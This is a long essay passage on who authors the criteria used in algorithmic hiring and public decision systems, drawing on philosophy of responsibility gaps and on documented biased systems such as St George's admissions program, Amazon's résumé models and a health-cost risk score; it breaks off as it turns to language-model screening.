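The recruiter may have experienced what Nguyen calls value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of a value, typically simplified or expressed as a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it. Nguyen describes two friends who cancelled dinners on a European holiday because they had not reached their Fitbit step goals.

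Law schools provide better evidence. Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who examined online discussions among prospective students. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking law schools, students had to choose between schools with different missions, which pushed them to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school, as defined by the rankings. The schools changed too, but they may have been responding to incentives, since they lost donations and applicants when their rank dropped.

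People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone can aim for a step count, stop after a few months to ask whether they feel healthier, and give it up if they don't. Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people change how they describe their values, from application capture, in which they describe them as before but decide each case by the metric. A recruiter under application capture would sincerely tell a researcher that merit means competence, judgment and decency to colleagues, but on a busy afternoon would pick the applicant who scored 84 over the one who scored 79. Asking recruiters what they value would miss this, so researchers need experiments to find out whether recruiters' working criteria shift.

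In his published paper, Nguyen explains the loss by arguing that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own circumstances. Following Elijah Millgram, he describes people trying out a goal, noticing whether life under it is absorbing or dreary, and changing it accordingly. Nguyen was miserable when he climbed rocks to advance up the difficulty scale, and began to enjoy it when he aimed for elegant movement instead. A captured person skips this adjustment, even if they chose the metric freely. This explanation doesn't depend on the captured value being alien to the person. An earlier version of the paper also argued that capture violates autonomy, but Nguyen dropped that argument after reading work on relational autonomy, much of it by feminist philosophers critical of idealised pictures of the independent individual, and he remains undecided about it.

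Institutions also have reasons to make their metrics hard to adjust. A number is useful to a large organisation only if it means the same thing to people who share little background. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people with local knowledge could say how large it was. A distant administration could manage acres much more easily, but acreage doesn't show how many people the land will feed.

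The argument applies only partly to recruiters. Nguyen is mainly concerned with people and groups whose own lives go worse under a borrowed value, whereas a recruiter's criteria affect other people, who gain nothing from standards tailored to the recruiter's temperament. The point about local knowledge does apply. The manager of a night shift may know that the job needs someone who stays calm when alone, and a fit score built for 3,000 posts across a company may leave that out.

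### What a shared measure makes possible

Nguyen largely accepts the objection that large groups need simple common measures. He once joined an effort to defend his university's humanities departments, and the group settled on targets of 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but nobody could have tracked that over the years. He calls this value swamping. The participants write the target themselves, but because many people have to coordinate around it, it leaves out whatever they can't easily communicate. He thinks this loss is worth accepting for vaccination or climate change. In hiring, a common measure means that different recruiters treat applicants with the same record alike, and an auditor can check that they do.

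How much fairness this brings depends on what the employer measures. In another of Nguyen's examples, a king wants to reward his soldiers equally. If he gives each of them ten acres, some plots may feed a family much better than others. If he instead gives each a hide, the amount of land needed to support a family, the plots may differ greatly in area. A common fit score likewise guarantees equal treatment for people with equal scores, but this does little for someone whose ability the score doesn't measure.

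Nguyen proposes "value federalism", modelled on the division of lawmaking between national, state and local governments. Some values are best pursued at large scale and others by small groups or individuals. In hiring, this might mean that legislatures rule out certain criteria, employers decide how much turnover matters, and teams decide what a particular job needs. But someone must still translate those decisions into software, which involves further choices.

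### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows this translation in Dutch public agencies. It starts from Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals directly with citizens and whose everyday choices in effect become policy. The officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom to make such choices. They estimated shopkeepers' incomes, phoned students to ask how they were doing, and might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw students arrive by car and decided they could pay for their own education.

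The agency began to mechanise the work in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each application but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the successive stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion belongs to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who define vague terms and decide which databases to link. An administrative court rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into the algorithm, which suggests that the programming involved considerable legal interpretation. Politicians approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers, but never explicitly debated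 whether the overall change was desirable.

Bovens and Zouridis accept that automation removed a good deal of arbitrariness, since software isn't influenced by details such as whether someone came by car. Research they cite found that decisions were of much better legal quality when an expert system fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. But the rigidity of automation also created a new kind of arbitrariness. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the system introduced in 1990.

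A later study makes it harder to say who holds the discretion. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77 percent of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in these systems, because programmers had been adding to the software for years. If nobody understands a rule well enough to endorse it, it may no longer have an author in the sense used here. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept some discretion but that the technology concealed it. Formally, ministers and senior managers must still approve each new application. Like the recruiter, they can reject a proposal that someone else has written.

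These agencies apply detailed legislation, so a court can compare the software with the law. An engineer who turns "fit" into a number has no statutory definition to follow, so they have more freedom than the designers of the grant system had.

### When a reviewer undoes a policy

One response would be to give some of this discretion back to reviewers, though Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. They distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who sets a system's goals, from practical decision-makers, who have the last word on individual cases. In their main example, an employment service uses software to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and recommend who should get training. Suppose the government wants to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications. A caseworker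 who gives training places to whoever is most likely to find a job would undo that policy while appearing to do good work.

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the strategic decision-maker as choosing an algorithm that maximises *F* = *g* + Σ *w*ₘ*ρ*ₘ. Here *g* is the main objective, such as employment, each *ρ* is a statistic that reflects a social value, such as the change in women's unemployment, and each *w* is the weight given to that value. If reviewers can override freely, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. Even if reviewers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, ignoring their behaviour can lead to the wrong choice of algorithm. A cautious strategic decision-maker could choose the algorithm with the best worst-case result across everything reviewers might do.

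Overrides can cancel a policy even when they are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 interview places, and a new policy would move 40 of them to people returning from career breaks. If recruiters reverse exactly those 40 recommendations, the override rate is only 4 percent, but the policy has no effect.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran simulations on a dataset of 506 housing records, using models and rules in place of the people. When they allowed 1 percent of decisions to differ, a wide range of value weightings was compatible with the results. In another test, simulated local reviewers corrected recommendations to match the recorded outcomes. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but a penalty for decisions that depended on the proportion of Black residents also rose, from 6.65 to 7.99. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The outcome was whether a house price was above or below the median,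 so both accuracies are close to guessing, and the penalties have standard errors of nearly 0.6. The simulations illustrate how reviewers could defeat a policy, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The argument also holds only if the policy is legitimate. Tschiatschek and colleagues assume that the system's goals reflect society's values, perhaps through a poll or a representative's decision, and acknowledge that their model is top-down and technocratic. Applicants gave a private employer no such mandate, although the employer can fairly claim to decide what its own jobs require. A recruiter who overrides a score because it unlawfully penalises pregnancy is defending public policy against the employer's own.

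Even a legitimate policy may leave gaps. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite Paula Boddington, who asks whether people can fully articulate their most fundamental values. An employer that can't explain what it means by "fit" leaves recruiters to supply part of the meaning, so telling them not to use their own criteria won't work. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling reviewers which values the system should serve, showing them statistics on decisions across the organisation, and examining why some reviewers often depart from the system's recommendations.

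### The applicant's claim

Applicants are judged by the criteria but are usually the last to learn what they are. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the system. It matters whether a judge or recruiter exercises sound judgment, but Ji thinks it also matters whether the people they assess have the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decisions made about them.

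Ji finds even the research on recourse too narrow. Recourse means telling people what they could change to get a different result, and it usually begins after someone has set the target. An applicant might learn that staying six months longer in each job would have raised their fit score. They can act on that advice, but it gives them no way to argue that long tenure is a poor sign of merit.

Applicants may also adopt the score as their own standard. Ji worries that rankings and recommendations shape which futures seem realistic or worth attempting, especially for people with few trusted advisers and little room for error. In Nguyen's terms, an applicant who plans a career around fit scores has undergone value capture. The applicant and the recruiter might then agree about merit only because both took their idea of it from the same score. Ji's argument is conceptual and opens with examples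 of people choosing a path for themselves, such as a student deciding to study computer science. It gives little guidance on how to weigh an applicant's view of a job against the employer's.

Bovens and Zouridis had already suggested practical measures. A hardship clause would let citizens point out circumstances that the algorithm ignores, though this, like an override, helps only in individual cases. Panels of the people affected could prompt lasting changes to the system. Publishing the decision rules would let citizens and interest groups challenge them in court. Ji cites critics who warn that participation may merely lend a system legitimacy unless it redistributes authority.

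Applicants are not impartial about criteria, however. In the earlier example, Candidate A would want skill to count heavily, and Candidate B would want the same for retention. An employer could reduce this problem by consulting people before they apply, or by asking unions and carers' groups. The people consulted may know things that the employer and the vendor don't, such as what a gap in a work history usually means. Nguyen discusses a similar defence of democracy by Hélène Landemore, who argues that participation produces better laws because citizens contribute knowledge of their own circumstances. By that reasoning, applicants have a strong claim to a say in what counts as evidence of merit, but a weaker claim to decide how much an employer should care about turnover.

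## Who answers for a criterion that no reviewer chose

An applicant who wants to dispute a criterion needs someone who can answer for it. Suppose Candidate A, who scored 55 and fell outside the top 20, writes to ask why. A had spent two years out of work caring for a parent. Because of that gap, the software put A's predicted retention at 40 instead of 70, which was enough to drop A below Candidate B. The recruiter signed the shortlist but never chose to count gaps against anyone. The vendor's engineers picked the data the software learned this from, but they made no decision about A. The manager who bought the software never asked how it predicted retention.

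Each of them has an excuse, so A may find nobody to blame. Philosophers have debated this kind of problem for two decades, though the debate began with machines that act on their own.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the original argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
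2. The user of an ordinary machine has this control, because the operating manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
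5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have foreseen that particular wait.

Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check each output in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software is meant for places without a pathologist, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument partly applies to hiring. A's employer has recruiters, but it bought the software because they couldn't read 200 applications, and nobody checked the 180 rejections.

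The third step fits hiring less well. If the retention model stays fixed between updates, the vendor can submit the same application with and without a career gap and compare the scores. Matthias accepts that people can probe a trained network this way, though no set of tests will reveal everything it has learned.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers whom to put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict the choices of a system that learns from experience, so Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire, but didn't control the choice of target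 if the aircraft really made it. Sparrow also rules out holding the aircraft responsible, because he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy.

That last premise doesn't directly apply to employment. An employer who can't say who is to blame for a rejection has not obviously failed the applicant in the way an army fails the people it kills, so a ban on hiring software would require a separate argument.

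Sparrow also discusses human approval, which is closer to the recruiter's situation. He thinks that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, until combat became too fast for people. But a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which software has already marked each aircraft as friend or enemy, and if the mark is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting. The pilot at least knows the standard, which is to shoot only at enemies, and relies on the software to estimate which aircraft are enemies. A recruiter who sees only total scores relies on software for both the standard and the estimate of how well each candidate meets it.

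### Three people with part of the responsibility

A's case doesn't depend on machine learning. If the employer had used a spreadsheet that subtracted points for career gaps, the recruiter, the person who wrote the formula and the manager could all have made the same excuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations created responsibility gaps long before learning machines did, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. They think AI adds new versions of this problem by involving more contributors and making what they produce together harder to understand.

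The excuses are not equally good. The recruiter could not have helped A without seeing A's application. The engineers never met A, but they could have anticipated applicants with career gaps. The manager has the weakest excuse, because nothing prevented the manager from asking what lowered a retention score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company executive who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads is culpable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular crash. The manager's case is a little different because the manager did not know how the score worked, but the vendor might have explained it in one meeting. If the vendor had refused, the manager would have been knowingly buying an unexplained product.

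Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes a recruiter, Susan, who values diversity and a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. When she reads every application herself, her choice expresses those values. When she follows a software ranking without understanding how it weighs experience against education, her choice partly expresses values she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can occur even when the software makes no mistakes and nobody has done anything blameworthy. It remains even if the software's criteria happen to match Susan's values exactly, because she did not understand those criteria when she followed the ranking.

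Zeiser proposes letting decision-makers see and endorse the tool's values, letting them customise those values, or building tools that leave value judgments to people. The first remedy would be enough to make the choice Susan's own, but it wouldn't make her an author of the criterion, because she still couldn't change it. If Susan's employer had knowingly chosen the weights, the criterion would have an author even though the decision wasn't fully Susan's. In A's case, nobody at the employer chose to penalise career gaps, and perhaps nobody at the vendor did either.

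### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to assign, people may assign it to whoever was closest to the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

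Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters that started the chain of failures.

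In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and 228 people died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on this aircraft had not yet been replaced. Elish acknowledges that the pilots made a fatal error, but argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had left them poorly prepared to take over when it disconnected.

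After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car was off. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also place some of the blame on Uber, for testing unfinished software on public roads, and on the state authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

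Elish also describes a case where no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians plainly could not have known about the overdoses.

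Hiring resembles the Therac-25 in some ways. A rejection attracts no publicity, the recruiter can't see the 180, and a pattern against carers would emerge slowly, from statistics. If it did emerge, people might well blame the vendor or the employer. But after a single complaint they might blame the recruiter, whose name is on the letter. An employer who tells A that "a person made the final decision" is pointing A to the person who knew least. Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied mostly American press coverage, so her work can't show how often recruiters take such blame.

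### Four gaps and what an override can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. Using their definitions, we can ask how much override power helps with each.

| Gap | What is missing | In A's case | What override power can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Everyone involved has an excuse | Close it for errors the recruiter could see and correct, but not for A's rejection |
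| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to another person | The recruiter can't say why A's retention score was 40 | Let the recruiter explain an override, but not a score they accepted |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to a court, parliament or other forum | Arises if A applied to a government agency | Very little, since it reveals nothing about the criteria |
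| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody checked how the software treated carers | Give the recruiter a way to act, but only on visible cases |

The power to override a decision matters most for culpability. If B's application had contained an obviously forged licence and the recruiter had let it through, the recruiter would have been at fault. The same power can make matters worse for A, because it suggests the recruiter could have prevented a rejection they never saw.

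Both kinds of accountability depend on explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who can't tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result. The doctor is free to reject the diagnosis but still can't explain it. For public accountability, they cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they had built for US states. An official who can override such a system could restore one family's benefits and still be unable to tell the legislature why the system had cut off the others.

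Human oversight could strengthen or weaken active responsibility. A recruiter who can act on a doubt has a reason to look for problems. But engineers may test less carefully, and a manager may buy less carefully, if they expect a recruiter to catch mistakes. To close this gap, an employer would have to give someone the job of examining the criteria, with the time and authority to do it.

Better explanations would help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think they are neither sufficient nor always necessary. An explanation given after the harm doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the harm. A manager who knows that a system is unpredictable can be responsible for deploying it even if they can't explain any particular output.

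### Whether the gap is real or harmful

Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one and argues that existing practices of moral responsibility can cope. People hold one another responsible in many ways besides punishment. *Find the Gap*, a 2024 paper on AI and responsible agency, quotes with approval Tigard's observation that we often do so to help others learn from their mistakes and to discourage repetition, whether or not they deserve to suffer. Demanding an answer is one such practice. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) describes how people's ordinary reactions to harm, including their demands for reasons, help identify who is responsible.

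In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to show when such gaps occur and why they would matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this if the builders kept the risk low and spread it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that the public should decide this, not engineers.

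A's rejection supports the sceptics up to a point. A simple comparison of applications with and without a gap would have revealed the penalty. The vendor and the manager can both be blamed for not running one, so there is no culpability gap here. Even the recruiter can help by passing on A's question and insisting on an answer.

The case has to change to produce a real responsibility gap. Suppose the software penalises only a rare combination of a career gap, a certain job title and a certain length of previous employment, which no reasonable test would have included. Nobody is to blame for what happened to A. But if the employer rereads the application, interviews A and has the vendor fix the model, it is hard to see what A has lost by having nobody to resent. Königs's second challenge is strong here, stronger than in Sparrow's example, where the victims are dead.

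All of this depends on A's letter. Most rejected applicants don't know that a career gap counted against them, and they can't compare their scores with anyone else's. The recruiter has no reason to investigate an application they never saw. If A doesn't write, nobody demands an answer, and the next carer gets the same score. Tigard's practices work well between people who can see what others have done to them. In hiring, someone must also have a duty to look for such patterns without waiting for a complaint, so active responsibility is the most important of the four gaps for applicants like A.

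Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), trace much of this debate to an older disagreement about the significance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People who think responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment will find a gap in the altered case, while those who think it is mainly about getting answers and improving conduct may find none if the employer responds.

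An employer might hope to avoid the question by having recruiters declare that they take full responsibility for every shortlist. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether a person could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by making such a declaration. A declaration could plausibly oblige the recruiter to deal with A's letter. But the recruiter still would not know why A scored 40 or be able to change how the software treats the next carer. If the employer used the declaration to deflect complaints, the employer would be deliberately creating a moral crumple zone.

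### Humanwashing

A company can also use the recruiter's presence to reassure people before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect.

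Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". In the remote-controlled machines that engineers described decades ago, sensor readings went to an operator, whose commands went back to the machine and completed a circuit. Most decision software has no such return path, so a recruiter's override never reaches the retention model. People also use "in the loop" to mean "kept informed", and Wilson and colleagues think this makes it easy to confuse receiving information with having control. They recognise a real loop in systems that keep learning from people's corrections, but add that such loops exist to improve the software, not to oversee it.

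Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies as evidence that adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the review, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. This is a reason not to assume that the combination will do better, but it doesn't show that human review is useless. The combination can still outperform the weaker of the two, and accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Wilson and colleagues also draw on Ben Green, who has studied oversight policies for government algorithms and argues that these policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

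The paper is conceptual. It does not count the companies that humanwash or test whether the phrase reassures anyone, and it proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do. Humanwashing also does not require a lie. A's employer could truthfully advertise that a recruiter approves every interview, and applicants might reasonably take this to mean that a recruiter had considered them.

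## Where the criteria came from in documented systems

For four years in the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that marked applicants down for their names and sex. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, had started writing it in the 1970s. He also assessed applications, and thought a computer could take over this slow work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone. About 70 percent of interviewees got an offer, so the written round largely decided who could study there.

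### A program that copied the selectors

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote rules to reproduce their choices. He hoped this would also remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

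The application form didn't ask about race, so the program classified people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. A non-European name could count against an applicant by 15 points, and being a woman by 3 on average. IEEE Spectrum describes these as deductions, but Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who helped to expose the program, remembers that a high score was bad. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking an administrator, William Evans, to enter the same applicant into the program twice in November 1986. The applicant scored 19 as a Caucasian man and would have got an interview, but scored 37 as a non-Caucasian woman and would have been rejected. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together, which supports Collier's version.

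Several people had earlier chances to object. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review took place a few years later, when staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Collier asked the dean how the school selected students, and the dean replied that Collier would not understand the program.

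Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote his account 34 years later, but the official record supports his main point. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated the school and found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, publishing its report in February 1988. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that month that the school accepted the allegations of bias as proven and had revised its procedures. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that as many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

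According to the editorial, the program reflected existing bias rather than introducing new bias. The agreement rate alone can't establish this. A program that introduced the penalties itself could have wrongly rejected 60 of 2,000 applicants and still matched fair assessors 97 percent of the time. The better evidence is that Franglen built the rules from the assessors' own past choices. The 1979 test could not have shown whether the assessors chose well, because it used their own grades as the standard.

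The penalty came only partly from the assessors. An assessor who marked down applicants with foreign names did so file by file, perhaps without noticing, and could have stopped at any time. Franglen wrote the habit into the program as a number, so after 1982 an assessor who changed their mind could no longer affect the first round unless someone edited the program. Franglen could edit it and knew what it contained. When Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse", which suggests that he had already adjusted it. Many other staff did not know what it contained, and the Commission criticised them for that. It recommended that where a school uses a program in selection, everyone who takes part should be responsible for finding out what the program contains.

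Writing the penalty into the program also made it possible to prove. The editorial notes that 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Nobody recorded the origins of Westminster's applicants, so the pool may have been less diverse. But its assessors could also have applied a harsher penalty than the program did, without recording a number that would prove it.

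### Ten years of résumés at Amazon

Unlike Franglen's program, which contained a rule that someone could read, Amazon's experimental recruiting software used models that derived their criteria from old résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. Each model recognised some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software rated candidates from one to five stars.

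Most of the résumés, which Amazon had received over ten years, came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models lowered the ratings of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. They raised the ratings of résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to the ability to write common programming languages, presumably because nearly every applicant listed it, so it did not help to tell them apart.

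Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models would not learn other discriminatory ways to sort people. If every model had one weight for each term, there would have been 25 million weights to check. Engineers can remove the criteria they recognise, but they decide little else about how the models sort people.

It is unclear how much the software affected anyone. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased, the software often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin doesn't report which outcome the models were trained to predict, so readers can't tell from his story whether a better target would have helped.

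### How "a good lead" became a credit score

Passi and Barocas could watch a team choose a target because one of them worked as a data scientist at the company during their fieldwork. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who needed a loan. The dealers called these people leads, and the subsidiary wanted to improve their "quality" so that the dealers would keep buying them.

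Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. The obvious evidence was dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them. The subsidiary had credit scores for about 10 percent of its leads, though only as ranges such as 476 to 525. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely. A good lead therefore came to mean a person with a credit score above 500, and the data scientist's task was to predict who among the other 90 percent had one.

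Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but together they changed who might get a loan. If the model had predicted dealers' decisions, it could have sent a person with a score of 480 to a dealer who had financed similar people before. Under the 500 rule, that person might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't think predicting dealers' decisions was clearly fairer. It would have repeated any prejudice in those decisions, whereas the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over.

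The model was barely better than chance near the threshold, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling apart different kinds of low credit score. He had helped discuss what made a lead good, but now described the problem in terms of the proxy. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company, though evidence from one company can't show how typical they are.

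### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can also perform well on the usual tests and still sort people badly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each patient's health care costs for the following year.

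The researchers compared risk scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

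To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This result depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, which is another choice of criterion. But at the same risk score, Black patients also did worse on measures such as blood pressure and diabetes severity.

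They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the results for the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
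| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict every outcome reasonably well, and a hospital could defend any of them. A hospital that mainly wants to reduce spending has reason to choose the first. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last, so choosing which outcome to predict also meant choosing how many Black patients would get help. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they did it.

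Doctors could have compensated for some of this. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar risk scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the sickest would have given 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on where patients received care, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment. Still, even with the doctors' discretion, the result was close to what the scores alone would have produced.

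Changing the target had a much larger effect. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost as the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This was a test on existing data, and the manufacturer had not yet introduced the change for patients. But it showed that a person able to change the target could remove most of a disparity that doctors had barely affected case by case.

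### How such cases come to light

Collier happened to walk past an open door. Dastin had sources willing to talk anonymously about a secret project. Obermeyer and colleagues had a commercial algorithm's inputs, target and predictions, along with data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. Without this access, an outsider would have seen only a list of scores from each system.

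These cases can't show how common bad criteria are, because nobody knows how many similar systems have never become public. They probably overrepresent failures, since journalists have little reason to write about a company that chooses a sensible target. They are also weak evidence about whether software makes selection worse, because there is seldom a good record of what people would have done without it. The health study comes closest to supporting a general conclusion, because many other developers also predict costs. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year, but Obermeyer and colleagues measured the disparity in only one commercial product.

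### Layers of criteria in a language-model screen

Language models are easier to test from outside, because researchers can pay for access and submit thousands of invented applications. But identifying who set the criteria is harder, because the criteria in a screening tool built on a language model can come from four parties.

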